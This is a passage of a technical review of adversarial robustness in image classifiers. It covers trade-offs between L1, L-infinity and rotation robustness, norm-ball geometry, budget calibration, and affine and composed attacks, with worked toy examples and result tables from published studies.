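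Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar problem in linear classifiers. A linear classifier that is invariant to circular shifts, where pixels that leave at one edge return at the other, has to weight every position equally, so its output depends only on the average brightness. Suppose one class is a row of 100 black pixels and the other is the same row with one white pixel. A linear classifier that puts all its weight on the white pixel's position has an L-infinity margin of 0.5, but a shift-invariant one has a margin of only 0.005. A non-linear rule that checks whether the brightest pixel exceeds 0.5 is also shift-invariant, yet keeps the margin of 0.5. Neural networks could in principle learn such rules, but Singla and colleagues show that very wide networks have linear boundaries in some simple cases, where shift invariance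 again reduces robustness.

Real equivariant networks are also far from invariant to small rotations. In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) compared a residual network on CIFAR-10 with an equivariant version with the same number of parameters. Equivariance lowered the attack success rate from 77.9% to 52.1% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 88.8% to 66.5% for shifts. These rates average over the attacks tried, so an attacker who picks the worst rotation for each picture would do at least as well. Flow attacks succeeded almost equally often on both networks. Two standard pixel attacks fooled almost all the networks completely, and Dumont and colleagues conclude that equivariance gave no significant protection against them.

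The results are less favourable still in a worst-case test. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with the full grid of rotations and shifts. An equivariant network built for 90-degree turns reached 16.9% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for an ordinary residual network. Adding randomly rotated and shifted pictures to the training data raised these figures to 71.6% and 58.3%. The ordinary network reached up to 78.9% when its training also penalized changes in its output between versions of the same picture. Equivariance therefore helps with rotations, but suitable training can replace it.

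Yang and colleagues also prove that spatial robustness need not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. Their main condition is that, among the rotated and shifted versions of a picture, which version one sees gives no further information about the label. This is reasonable for most photographs but fails on Tramèr and Boneh's distribution, where the position of a value shows whether it is the strong feature, so the two proofs do not contradict each other. Yang and colleagues' result also does not cover robustness to pixel noise.

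More recent work reports that equivariance can also help with noise. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) built networks with rotation- and scale-equivariant layers and trained them without adversarial examples. A ten-layer network with only equivariant convolutions kept 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. For comparison, Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity specialist kept 71.0% under a larger budget, 4/255.

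The benefit varied widely between designs. Networks with an equivariant layer followed by ordinary layers had almost no accuracy left under stronger PGD attacks. On pictures with added corruptions such as blur and fog, the design with both rotation and scale branches averaged 3.0% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.01, below the ordinary network's 7.3%. The theory offered to explain the gain is incomplete. Wang and colleagues prove that a rotation-equivariant network is equally sensitive to pixel changes in a picture and in its rotated copies, but that sensitivity could still be high.

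Equivariance thus removes part of the vulnerability to rotations, and in some designs it may improve pixel robustness without adversarial training. The main experiments of Wang and colleagues include no rotation attack, so they don't show whether the same network resists both rotations and pixel noise. *Can we have it all?* gives reason to doubt that it would, because even its equivariant networks lost pixel robustness as training made them more robust to larger transformations.

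### The black border

Tramèr and Boneh's own reply to the data explanation is the switch described earlier, which needs no new architecture. It picks a specialist by checking for the black edges of rotated CIFAR-10 pictures and would reach the benchmark average accuracy of 76.8%. Their network trained with the avg strategy, which targets this same measure, reached only 73.0%. It did not learn the switch, and Tramèr and Boneh take this as a possible sign of a limitation of adversarial training.

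A classifier with no average trade-off exists for these pictures and attacks, so the 3.8-point loss in average accuracy cannot come from a conflict in the data. The argument doesn't extend to union accuracy, because the specialists' separate accuracies guarantee the switching system only about 54% on that measure, well below the 65.7% that joint training achieved.

The border also depends on how one fills the empty corners. Engstrom and colleagues tried filling them with a mirror image of the picture instead. Networks trained with one kind of filling did much worse on the other, while training on a random mixture roughly matched the better of the two results. A switch based on black pixels would fail on mirrored edges and on MNIST, where the background is already black. To rule out a data conflict in those cases, one would need a classifier that recognises rotation from the content of the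 picture, or one that works without detecting whether the picture has been rotated.

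## How norm-ball geometry and budget choice decide whether there is a conflict

Every proof of a conflict so far assumes particular budgets, which researchers choose. Some pairs of budgets make a conflict in union accuracy between two norms impossible, and cutting one budget by 3% is enough to end the mutual exclusion that Tramèr and Boneh proved. These two facts give some support to the view that the trade-off results from the choice of budgets.

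### When one ball contains the other

An L1 attacker changes a single value the most by spending the whole budget ε₁ on it. If ε₁ is no larger than the L-infinity budget ε∞, every L1 change is also a permitted L-infinity change. At the other extreme, an L-infinity attacker who moves all d values by ε∞ makes a change of L1 size dε∞. If ε₁ is at least that large, the L1 ball contains the L-infinity ball. Neither ball contains the other only if

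$$\epsilon_\infty < \epsilon_1 < d\,\epsilon_\infty$$

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 colour values, so at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the L1 budget has to lie between 0.03 and 96.4 for neither norm ball to contain the other. The usual L1 budget is 12. The lower limit lets an L1 attacker change one colour value by 8/255, and the upper limit is enough to turn 32 black pixels white.

When one perturbation set contains another, a model that is robust to the larger set is also robust to the smaller one. The specialist for the larger set therefore reaches the union benchmark by itself, so there is no trade-off in union accuracy. Average accuracy can still fall, because training against large perturbations can reduce accuracy under small ones. For example, accuracy on unaltered images, which belong to every ball, fell as Kang and colleagues raised their L-infinity training budget.

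### The union and its convex hull

At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the L2 ball of radius 0.5 lies inside neither of the other two balls. A model that resists both L1 and L-infinity changes still gets some L2 robustness without training for it. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, worked out how much. The largest Lp ball that fits inside the union of the L1 and L-infinity balls has radius

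$$r_{\text{union}}=\Big[(d-1)\,t^{\,p}+\epsilon_\infty^{\,p}\Big]^{1/p},\qquad t=\frac{\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty}{d-1}$$

On CIFAR-10, robustness within an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 and an L1 ball of radius 12 guarantees robustness to L2 changes only up to a size of about 0.22, less than half of the usual L2 budget. The change that sets this limit alters one value by 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 by just under 1/255. Any larger change in the same direction is outside both balls, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

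The convex hull of the two balls contains every weighted average of their points, and a larger ball fits inside it:

$$r_{\text{hull}}=\frac{\epsilon_1}{\left(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^q\right)^{1/q}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Here α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the ratio is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the L2 radius is 12/√382.25, or 0.614. Croce and Hein (2022) report 0.6178, slightly more than the formula gives. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 lies between the two radii, so whether robustness to L1 and L∞ perturbations also gives L2 robustness at that budget depends on which formula applies.

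The larger radius applies to a linear classifier because its boundary is flat. All inputs on one side of a flat boundary form a half-space, and a half-space that contains two points also contains every weighted average of them. If both balls lie on the correct side, so does their convex hull. The distance formula for linear classifiers leads to almost the same number. Write s for the size of the score at the input. Resisting L1 changes requires s to be at least ε₁‖w‖∞, and resisting L-infinity changes requires it to be at least ε∞‖w‖₁. Since ‖w‖₂² is never larger than ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞, the L2 margin satisfies

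$$\frac{s}{\|w\|_2}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\epsilon_1\,\epsilon_\infty}\;\approx\;0.614$$

A curved decision boundary could bend inwards between the two balls and come as close as 0.22 to the input without touching either ball. Croce and Hein tested whether networks learn boundaries like this. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with several pairs of budgets, from ε∞ = 4/255 with ε₁ = 24 to ε∞ = 16/255 with ε₁ = 6. All the pairs have the same product ε₁ε∞ and so nearly the same hull radius, but their union radii range from 0.13 to 0.44. Accuracy under L2 attacks was similar for every pair, as the hull formula predicts. This result supports training on L1 and L-infinity attacks alone.

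At the usual budgets, the conflict is mainly between the other two norms, because a model robust to both already has most of the robustness that L2 requires. An L2 budget of 1 would add a third, separate requirement.

### The toy distribution with smaller budgets

In the worked example of Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, with d = 400, α = 2 and η = 0.1, an L-infinity budget of 2η lets an attacker lower the mean of the weak features' sum from 40 to −40 for inputs labelled +1. The sum's standard deviation is 20.

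If the budget is η/2 instead, the attacker lowers the mean of the sum by only 20. The sign of the sum is wrong only when noise pulls the sum down by more than one standard deviation, so it is right for 84.1% of inputs. Under an L1 attack with a budget of 2, it is right for 97.1%, as before. The two accuracies average 90.6%, and the two perturbation sets are no longer mutually exclusive.

Under an L-infinity budget ε, the sum's accuracy is Φ(2 − 20ε). Its average accuracy over both attacks stays above 50% as long as its L-infinity accuracy exceeds 2.9%, which holds for ε up to 0.195, or 1.95η. At 2η, the theorem applies to every classifier. Mutual exclusion therefore begins between 1.95η and 2η.

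A milder conflict begins much earlier, and a better classifier than the plain sum shows its size. This classifier outputs

$$\text{sign}\Big(200\,\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}(x_0)+\sum_{i=1}^{400}x_i\Big)$$

When x₀ has the right sign, the first term cancels half of the L-infinity attacker's shift. Because only the sign of x₀ counts, an L1 attacker gains a fixed amount by reversing it and must use the rest of its budget on weak features, where it has little effect. Tramèr and Boneh use this design to show that union accuracy of at least 65% is possible with budgets of 1.5η and 3. At the same budgets, an affine attack, which mixes the two perturbation types, still limits every classifier to 50% accuracy.

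The table gives accuracies in per cent for an L1 budget of 2 and p₀ = 0.95. The last column is the no-trade-off benchmark, the average of the two specialists' accuracies.

| L-infinity budget | Sum alone, under L-infinity | Sum alone, average | Sum and x₀, average | Specialists, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (η/2) | 84.1 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 96.5 |
| 0.10 (η) | 50.0 | 73.6 | 81.8 | 96.1 |
| 0.15 (1.5η) | 15.9 | 56.5 | 66.5 | 96.1 |
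| 0.20 (2η) | 2.3 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 96.1 |

At 2η, always answering +1 is right 50% of the time, which is better than either classifier. At the smaller budgets, no classifier can beat the combined one by more than about two percentage points. We can check this by having the L-infinity attacker shift every weak feature by the full budget and the L1 attacker reverse x₀, then calculating the best possible guess for each resulting input. At η/2, that guess is right about 93% of the time.

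The unavoidable loss is therefore about 4 points at η/2, 14 at η, 29 at 1.5η and 46 at 2η. The conflict comes from the data, because the feature that survives one attack fails under the other, and the budgets determine how large the loss is. The loss at η/2 is close to the 4.5 points of average accuracy that Tramèr and Boneh's best joint model lost on CIFAR-10.

Reducing the L1 budget has a similar effect. An L1 attacker with a budget below 1 cannot reverse the sign of x₀, so a classifier that uses only that sign is 95% accurate under either attack, even when the L-infinity budget is 2η. This accuracy is at most about two percentage points below the benchmark.

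Nobody knows the equivalent of η for photographs, so we can't use the toy model to determine whether a budget of 8/255 corresponds to the top row of the table or the bottom one.

### Matching budgets across perturbation types

We can say that two types of robustness conflict "at comparable strength" only if we have a rule for matching their budgets. Researchers have several such rules.

The simplest way to choose budgets is to follow convention. Croce and Hein chose their 2019 L-infinity and L2 budgets to match earlier papers, which makes results comparable with older ones but doesn't make the attackers equally strong. They set the L1 budget by geometry, so that √(ε₁ε∞) was slightly above the L2 budget. In their later ImageNet work, an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 255 likewise give an L2 radius of almost exactly 2, the L2 budget they used. However, this method fixes only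 the product of the L1 and L-infinity budgets. L-infinity and L1 budgets of 4/255 and 24 imply the same L2 radius as 16/255 and 6, but the L1 and L-infinity problems are very different.

Another approach is to choose budgets that do equal damage to a reference model, but the choice then depends on the model. Croce and Hein's L1 budget looks far too large when tested on their model trained only against L-infinity attacks, while their L-infinity budget looks far too large on the model trained only against L1 attacks. An ordinary network can't show which of Tramèr and Boneh's budgets does more damage, because both attacks reduce its accuracy to zero.

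Kang and colleagues instead compare each attack with the best defence against it, using adversarial training accuracy, which is the highest accuracy that adversarial training against the attack achieves at a given test budget. The budget range described earlier starts where this accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the ordinary 87% and ends where it drops below 25%, or where the pictures start to confuse people if that happens first. Kang and colleagues double the budget repeatedly across this range, then keep the six budgets whose adversarial training accuracies come closest to the six for L-infinity.

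For their patterned-noise attack, the candidates run from 6.25 to 3,200, which gives ten budgets to choose from.

This calibration doesn't favour either specialist. Judged roughly this way, Tramèr and Boneh's budgets are fairly well matched, since their specialists reached 71.0% under L-infinity and 66.2% under L1. Croce and Hein's are less well matched, at 48.1% and 59.5%. The calibration changes whenever training improves. In 2022 Croce and Hein raised the best known accuracy at an L1 budget of 12 from 60.3% to 70.2%, partly by using a larger network and extra data. An L1 budget matched using the old accuracy would have been too small judged by the new one.

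Budgets were originally meant to keep altered pictures looking the same to people, but norms track visibility poorly. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ_1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an L1 budget of 20, once without further limits and once with a cap of 4/255 on the change to any single value. The cap lowered the success rate only from 89.4% to 85.5%, but the median LPIPS distance, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, fell from 0.0155 to 0.0049. Two attacks with the same L1 budget can therefore differ about threefold in measured visibility.

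The largest single change isn't a reliable guide either. Across the successful attacks, its rank correlation was 0.34 with LPIPS and 0.42 with DISTS, another learned measure. Shirian and colleagues add that lower distances on these measures don't show that people would miss the changes.

None of these methods gives a neutral way to match the budget for one perturbation type to the budget for another, so a claim about two types is safer when it holds over a range of budgets. Kang and colleagues apply this standard.

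### Gaps measured at different budgets

The choice of budgets can determine whether a weakness appears. The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, of three CIFAR-10 networks trained only against L-infinity attacks. Those in the first row are converted from the error rates in Croce and Hein's 2019 paper.

| Experiment | L-infinity budget | L1 budget | Unaltered pictures | Under L-infinity | Under L1 |
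|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, 2019, small network | 2/255 | 2 | 72.9 | 47.5 | 60.4 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, wide ResNet | 4/255 | 7.8 | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 |
| Croce and Hein, 2022, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 12 | 84.0 | 48.1 | 6.3 |

At the smallest budgets, the network trained only against L-infinity attacks is more accurate under L1 attacks than under L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy is 47.5% both under L-infinity attacks alone and under all three norms together, because the L1 and L2 attacks fool it on no further pictures. A network that Croce and Hein trained against all three norms with the max strategy reached only 42.9% under all three. At the larger budgets, however, L-infinity training gives the network almost no robustness to L1 attacks, so the small-budget result doesn't show that L-infinity training is enough in general or that joint training is generally harmful.

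The table doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, because the networks also differ and the L1 attacks of 2019 were weaker than later ones. The same problem affects the headline union gaps, which are 5.1 points for Tramèr and Boneh's max model and 4.1 for Croce and Hein's. L1 was the harder norm in the first case and L-infinity in the second, so we can't conclude that the trade-off shrank between 2019 and 2022, or that it is typically about 5 points.

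### Where the adversarial examples lie

The L1 and L-infinity balls always overlap, since both contain all sufficiently small changes. Removing an adversarial example from the overlap helps against both attackers. A conflict must come from changes that are in one ball but not the other, so the location of the adversarial examples matters as much as the shape of the balls.

Croce and Hein checked this in 2019 on ordinary networks for four datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. No adversarial examples from their L1 attack lay in the L-infinity ball, and none from their L-infinity attack lay in the L1 ball. This held even though most of the L1 ball's volume is inside the L-infinity ball. They conclude that the two attacks exploit very different regions and that resisting perturbations from the union of the two balls is much harder than resisting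 those from one.

An attack returns one adversarial example, but others may exist. An L1 attacker with no limit on individual values has no reason to avoid large changes to a few of them. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues tested whether L1 attacks need such changes. They kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to each colour value, which confines the attack to the overlap of an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball. After every step, the attack replaces its perturbation with the nearest one that satisfies both limits, so it can spread the budget over more values.

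They ran three L1 attacks on six ordinary networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations, they found the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. The cap was never looser than 32/255, and its median was 8/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success. The median largest change fell by 80%, and the effective number of altered values nearly tripled.

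The 97% figure is partly a product of the selection rule, which accepts nothing below 95%, so results at a fixed cap are more informative. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an L1 budget of 4, one attack succeeded on 95.6% of pictures without a cap and on 86.5% with a cap of 8/255, the usual L-infinity budget. Most of the pictures vulnerable to the L1 attack therefore also had an adversarial example inside both the L1 and L-infinity balls.

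Shirian and colleagues ran a further experiment that explains how this fits with Croce and Hein's result. They took finished L1 attacks and capped every change at 16/255. One attack's success rate fell to 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when it respected the cap from the start. Another's fell to 3.8%, compared with 91.9%. The adversarial examples that an uncapped attack finds depend on a few large changes, but a search inside the overlap of the L1 and L∞ balls finds different ones that work nearly as well.

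Shirian and colleagues' results do not show that the overlap contained many adversarial examples at Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 budgets, which were 2/255 for L-infinity and 2 for L1. At that L1 budget, Shirian and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 networks needed L-infinity caps of 16/255 or 32/255 to keep 95% of their success. Their main L1 budgets, 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, are far below the usual 12 and 255. Larger budgets might make the overlap more important for ordinary networks, since doubling the L1 budget led to an equal or tighter cap in all 18 combinations.

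Some of the uncapped attacks also missed adversarial examples. On an ImageNet transformer, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, even though every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it. The percentages of success kept under a cap are therefore sometimes too high.

The trade-off concerns robust models, for which the results are mixed. On networks trained against L-infinity attacks, the strongest L1 attack could not keep 95% of its success under any cap tested, on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. One would expect this if L-infinity training removes adversarial examples made of many small changes and leaves those that need a few large ones. The same attack kept 95% of its success under a cap of 32/255 on a network trained against L1 attacks, and under a cap of 64/255 on one trained against all three norms.

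Tramèr and Boneh's L1 attack gave a different result on the L-infinity-trained ImageNet network, where it was as successful with a cap of 4/255 as without one. The capped version also handles the L1 limit differently from the original, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cap.

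## Attacks that combine perturbation types

An attacker can add faint noise to a picture and also rotate it slightly. Union accuracy does not test such combinations. A model can withstand every permitted L-infinity change and every permitted L1 change, yet fail on a mixture of the two.

### The affine attack

Tramèr and Boneh introduced an attacker who divides one allowance between two types. This affine attack spends a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other on the same input, and β can differ from input to input. Its perturbation set is

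$$S_{\text{affine}}=\bigcup_{0\le\beta\le1}\{\,\beta u+(1-\beta)v:\ u\in S_1,\ v\in S_2\,\}$$

For two norm balls, this set is exactly the convex hull of their union:

1. Every mixture βu + (1 − β)v is a weighted average of a point in S₁ and a point in S₂, so it lies in the hull.
2. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of points from the two balls. Let β be the total weight of the points from S₁. Their own average, u, lies in S₁ because a ball is convex, and the average of the remaining points, v, lies in S₂ for the same reason. The hull point is therefore βu + (1 − β)v, which the affine attacker can reach.

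With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 12 for L1, an attacker who uses half of each can change six colour values by 1 and the other 3,066 by 4/255. The combined change has an L1 norm of about 54 and an L-infinity norm of 1, so it far exceeds both budgets.

### Mixed norms and linear classifiers

Claim 3 in Tramèr and Boneh's paper states that a linear classifier has the same error against the affine attack as against the union. An attacker has to lower the score of the correct class, and the most that a mixture of L-infinity and L1 changes can lower it is

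$$\beta\,\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1+(1-\beta)\,\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty\;\le\;\max\big(\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1,\ \epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty\big)$$

The left side is a weighted average of the damage that each pure attack can do, so it never exceeds the larger of the two. The attacker does best by using only the more damaging type. With weights (3, −1, 0.5), an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1 lowers the score by up to 0.45, and an L1 attack with a budget of 0.2 lowers it by up to 0.6. An even mixture lowers it by at most 0.525.

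Tramèr and Boneh extend the claim to models that are linear within the two balls around each input. Strictly, the model has to be linear across the convex hull of the two balls, since a mixture can lie outside both. A ReLU network meets this condition if one of its linear regions contains both balls, because each region is convex and so contains their hull. Croce and Hein used this fact in 2019 to prove robustness in all the norms between L1 and L-infinity from L1 and L-infinity distances alone.

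### A non-linear classifier that fails on the mixture

Theorem 11 shows what can go wrong without linearity. It uses the toy distribution with α = 2, at least 200 weak features, and a strong feature x₀ that matches the label 97.7% of the time. The budgets are 3/√d for L-infinity, which equals 1.5η, and 3 for L1. Tramèr and Boneh prove that one non-linear classifier has at most 35% error against the union, but that every classifier has at least 50% error against the affine attack. The classifier is

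$$f(x)=\text{sign}\Big(3\,\text{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i\Big)$$

For inputs labelled +1, the second term has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The L-infinity attacker lowers this term by 6 but cannot reverse x₀. The L1 attacker can reverse x₀, but that lowers the first term only from 3 to −3, and the rest of its budget has little effect on the weak features.

If the classifier used 3x₀ instead of 3 sign(x₀), the L1 attacker could move x₀ from 1 to −2 and lower the score by 9. With 400 weak features, accuracy under L1 attacks would then be 15.5%, compared with 65.5% with 3 sign(x₀). The table shows what each attack does to a typical input labelled +1 when d = 400.

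| Attack | Strong feature | Mean of each weak feature | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 0.1 | 99.3 |
| L-infinity, budget 0.15 | Still positive | −0.05 | 67.6 |
| L1, budget 3 | Just below zero | 0.095 | 65.5 |
| Affine, two-thirds L-infinity and one-third L1 | 0 | 0 | At most 50, for any classifier |

The affine attacker can remove all information about the label without reversing either kind of feature. Setting x₀ to zero takes an L1 change of 1, a third of the L1 budget. Moving the mean of every weak feature to zero takes an L-infinity change of η, two-thirds of the L-infinity budget. The two fractions add up to exactly 1, so the attacker can make both changes. Neither pure attack can do this, because L-infinity noise of 0.15 barely moves x₀, and cancelling the weak features would take an L1 change of 40.

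The 35% figure needs a small correction, which does not remove the gap between the union and the mixture. In the proof, the L1 attacker uses a perturbation of 2 to reverse x₀, although slightly more than 1 is enough to change its sign. Using the difference to perturb weak features raises the union error to about 37% when d is 200, and the 35% bound holds only when d is at least about 740.

By Claim 3, no linear classifier could show such a gap. For a non-linear model, robustness to both balls does not guarantee robustness on their hull. This matters for Croce and Hein's method, which trains only on L1 and L-infinity attacks and relies on the hull result to cover L2. In their experiments, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned this way reached 68.1% accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 67.0% for one fine-tuned on all three norms with the max strategy. But those L2 attacks had a budget of 0.5, and the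 mixed CIFAR-10 change described above has an L2 size of 2.6, so good accuracy under them leaves much of the hull untested.

### Noise mixed with rotation

When one of the perturbation types is a rotation or shift, even a linear classifier can be less robust to a mixture of the types than to their union. Theorem 4 covers linear classifiers on the toy distribution when x₀ is normally distributed and a spatial attacker can move it to one of N positions. If N is greater than 2, all the weights are positive, and x₀ has the largest weight, then the affine attack, which mixes L-infinity noise with spatial moves, causes strictly more errors than the union of the two.

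Tramèr and Boneh prove this by constructing an input that survives both pure attacks. The input has a score of 1.1, in units where L-infinity noise can lower the score by at most 1. They choose its features so that the most harmful spatial move, swapping x₀ with its neighbour x₁, also lowers the score by 1. Either attack alone leaves a score of 0.1, so the classifier is still right. The swap involves only two positions, so an affine attacker can make it with 2/N of the spatial budget and still use 1 − 2/N of the noise. With N = 49, the swap lowers the score by 1 and the noise lowers it by another 0.96, to −0.86, so the classifier is wrong.

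Claim 3 fails here because a spatial attack's damage is not proportional to its budget. Half of a norm budget does half the damage to a linear score, but in this example 4% of the spatial budget does the full damage. Inputs close to the constructed one behave the same way, so the error rate rises, but the theorem doesn't quantify the increase.

### Affine attacks on trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh ran affine attacks on networks they had trained with the max strategy. To mix L-infinity and L1 changes, the attack alternates between updating one and updating the other. To mix noise with rotation, it picks random shifts of up to 3β pixels and rotations of up to 30β degrees. It then applies an L-infinity attack to each result, using a fraction 1 − β of the noise budget, and keeps the worst case. The accuracies on 1,000 test pictures, in per cent, were as follows.

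| Data and perturbation types | Union | Affine attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation-translation | 65.7 | 56.0 | 9.7 |
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation-translation | 83.8 | 62.6 | 21.2 |

They left out mixtures of norms on MNIST because of gradient masking.

The results fit the theory. Mixing two norms does little extra damage, while mixing noise with rotation more than doubles the MNIST network's error rate. Tramèr and Boneh slightly understate the mixed-norm attack's strength when they describe it as no stronger than the union. It fooled this network on 31 pictures that the separate attacks did not, though it would have gained nothing against a linear model. With a better search, the separate attacks might have succeeded on some of those pictures, so curved decision boundaries may not explain the whole drop.

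The larger drops with rotation also fit Engstrom and colleagues' finding that the angles that fool an ImageNet network are scattered across the permitted range, with gaps between them. An attacker who uses only half of the range may therefore still find a harmful angle, and can combine it with half of the noise budget.

### Both budgets in full

The affine attacker has to use less noise to use more rotation, but a stronger attacker can apply both in full. For norm balls, the stronger attacker's perturbation set is S₁ + S₂, which contains every sum of a change from one ball and a change from the other. The table compares four attackers on the linear classifier with weights (3, −1, 0.5), an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and an L1 budget of 0.2. *How Much Do ℓ_1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* studies the capped attack.

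| Attack | Perturbation set | Largest reduction in the score |
|---|---|---|
| L1 with a cap on each value | Intersection of the balls | 0.40 |
| Either type, but not both | Union | 0.60 |
| Affine | Convex hull of the union | 0.60 |
| Both types in full | Sum | 1.05 |

Adding two perturbations, each within the full budget for its own norm, gives twice an even affine mixture, so an attack using both budgets in full is never stronger than an affine attack with doubled budgets. Part of the extra damage therefore comes from the larger total budget.

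On the toy distribution, with budgets of η for L-infinity and 2 for L1, the non-linear classifier from Theorem 11 averages about 79% accuracy over the two separate attacks when d is 400. An attacker who can use both budgets in full at once can set x₀ and the means of all the weak features to zero, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy.

Which attacker is more realistic depends on what the budgets limit. Rowe and colleagues argue that splitting the budget restricts the attacker unreasonably when one type is spatial, because adding faint noise to a rotated picture doesn't change how it looks to people. *Position* (2024) suggests that, for security, union and compositional errors may both be more realistic measures than average error, because attackers will keep looking for weaknesses. The case against splitting the budget is less clear for L1 and L-infinity, where both budgets limit changes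 to the same pixel values.

In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues applied L-infinity noise on top of rotations and shifts and found that the two losses of accuracy roughly added up. In 2022, Rowe and colleagues proved that no linear classifier of the form sign(w·x) exceeds 50% accuracy against this composed attack on the toy distribution if d is at least 24 and η is at least 1/√d. Their proof gives the attacker an L-infinity budget of 2η and lets the spatial attack move x₀ to d/8 other positions.

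Their proof narrows down the weights that the best such classifier could have:

1. It should ignore the features that x₀ cannot reach, because the noise reverses them and they only do harm.
2. It must give some weight to every position that x₀ can reach. Otherwise the attacker moves x₀ to a position with no weight, and only reversed features remain.
3. Those weights should be equal, or the attacker moves x₀ to the position with the least weight.

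The classifier then adds up x₀ and the reversed features around it. With d = 400 and η = 0.1, the noise lowers x₀ from 1 to 0.8, while the 50 other features add up to −5 on average. The sum has the right sign only about 28% of the time, even if x₀ always matches the label.

Rowe and colleagues suggest that deep networks might do better in this setting. On the closely related data of Theorem 2, the limit of about 57.5% for 49 positions allows little improvement, because an attacker who can use both types together does at least as much damage as the separate attacks.

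### Training against noise and rotation together

Rowe and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES against L-infinity noise, rotations and shifts, their union, or their composition. For a fifth network, training switched at random between noise, spatial changes and compositions of the two. The composed attack first searches a grid for the most harmful rotation and shift, then adds noise of up to 0.031, about 8/255. The accuracies below are percentages for the highest robustness weight they tried.

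| Training | Unaltered pictures | L-infinity | Rotation-translation | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Rotation-translation only | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Union | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Composition only | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Random switching | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

On at least 35.6% of the pictures, the union-trained network withstands each perturbation type separately but not both together. This is much larger than the 9.7-point drop caused by the affine attack, though the network, training method and noise budget also differ.

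Some of that weakness is avoidable. Random switching raised accuracy under the composed attack by 21 points and lowered union accuracy by less than one point. Its accuracy under the composed attack was also almost 16 points higher than that of training on compositions alone, even though composition training targets that attack. One possible reason is that composition training picks the worst of ten random rotations and shifts before adding noise, and the worst picture without noise may not be the worst with it. The test attack uses a similar shortcut, so the true accuracies may be lower than those in the table.

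On MNIST, the union-trained network fell from 91.3% under the union to 44.5% under the composition. Random switching again did best, with 61.7%.

### Longer sequences of changes

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combined up to six changes: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and L-infinity noise. The attack applies them one after another, and each can use its own full range. The order matters because a rotation after the noise also rotates the noise. Six changes can be ordered in 720 ways, and trying them all for each picture would be slow.

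Their attack learns the order instead. It keeps a table with a weight for each change at each position in the sequence, and blends the changes according to these weights. It then adjusts the weights to raise the classifier's loss, and converts them into a single best order. It uses gradient steps to set the strength of each change within that order.

Their defence, generalized adversarial training, trains on images that combine perturbations. It starts from an L-infinity-trained network, because training from scratch was unstable. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

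| Training | Unaltered pictures | Five changes without noise, learned order | All six, random order | All six, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity only | 87.0 | 21.3 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Composed, random order | 82.3 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 18.8 |
| Composed, learned order | 82.1 | 66.6 | 32.3 | 21.8 |

The network trained against L-infinity perturbations did worse than the ordinary one against the five changes without noise, so here too, training against one type went with weakness to others. Composed training helped greatly, but the best network still failed on 78% of pictures when the attacker could use all six changes. On ImageNet, the accuracy of a network trained this way fell from 60.0% on unaltered pictures to 38.9% under the five changes, and to 11.8% when the attack also added noise.

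Hsiung and colleagues see signs of a trade-off between L-infinity robustness and robustness to the other five changes, but their evidence is weak. On a wide ResNet, training with a learned order instead of a random one raised accuracy under all six changes from 20.1% to 21.9% and lowered accuracy under the five without L-infinity from 67.8% to 66.7%. On the ResNet-50, both accuracies rose.

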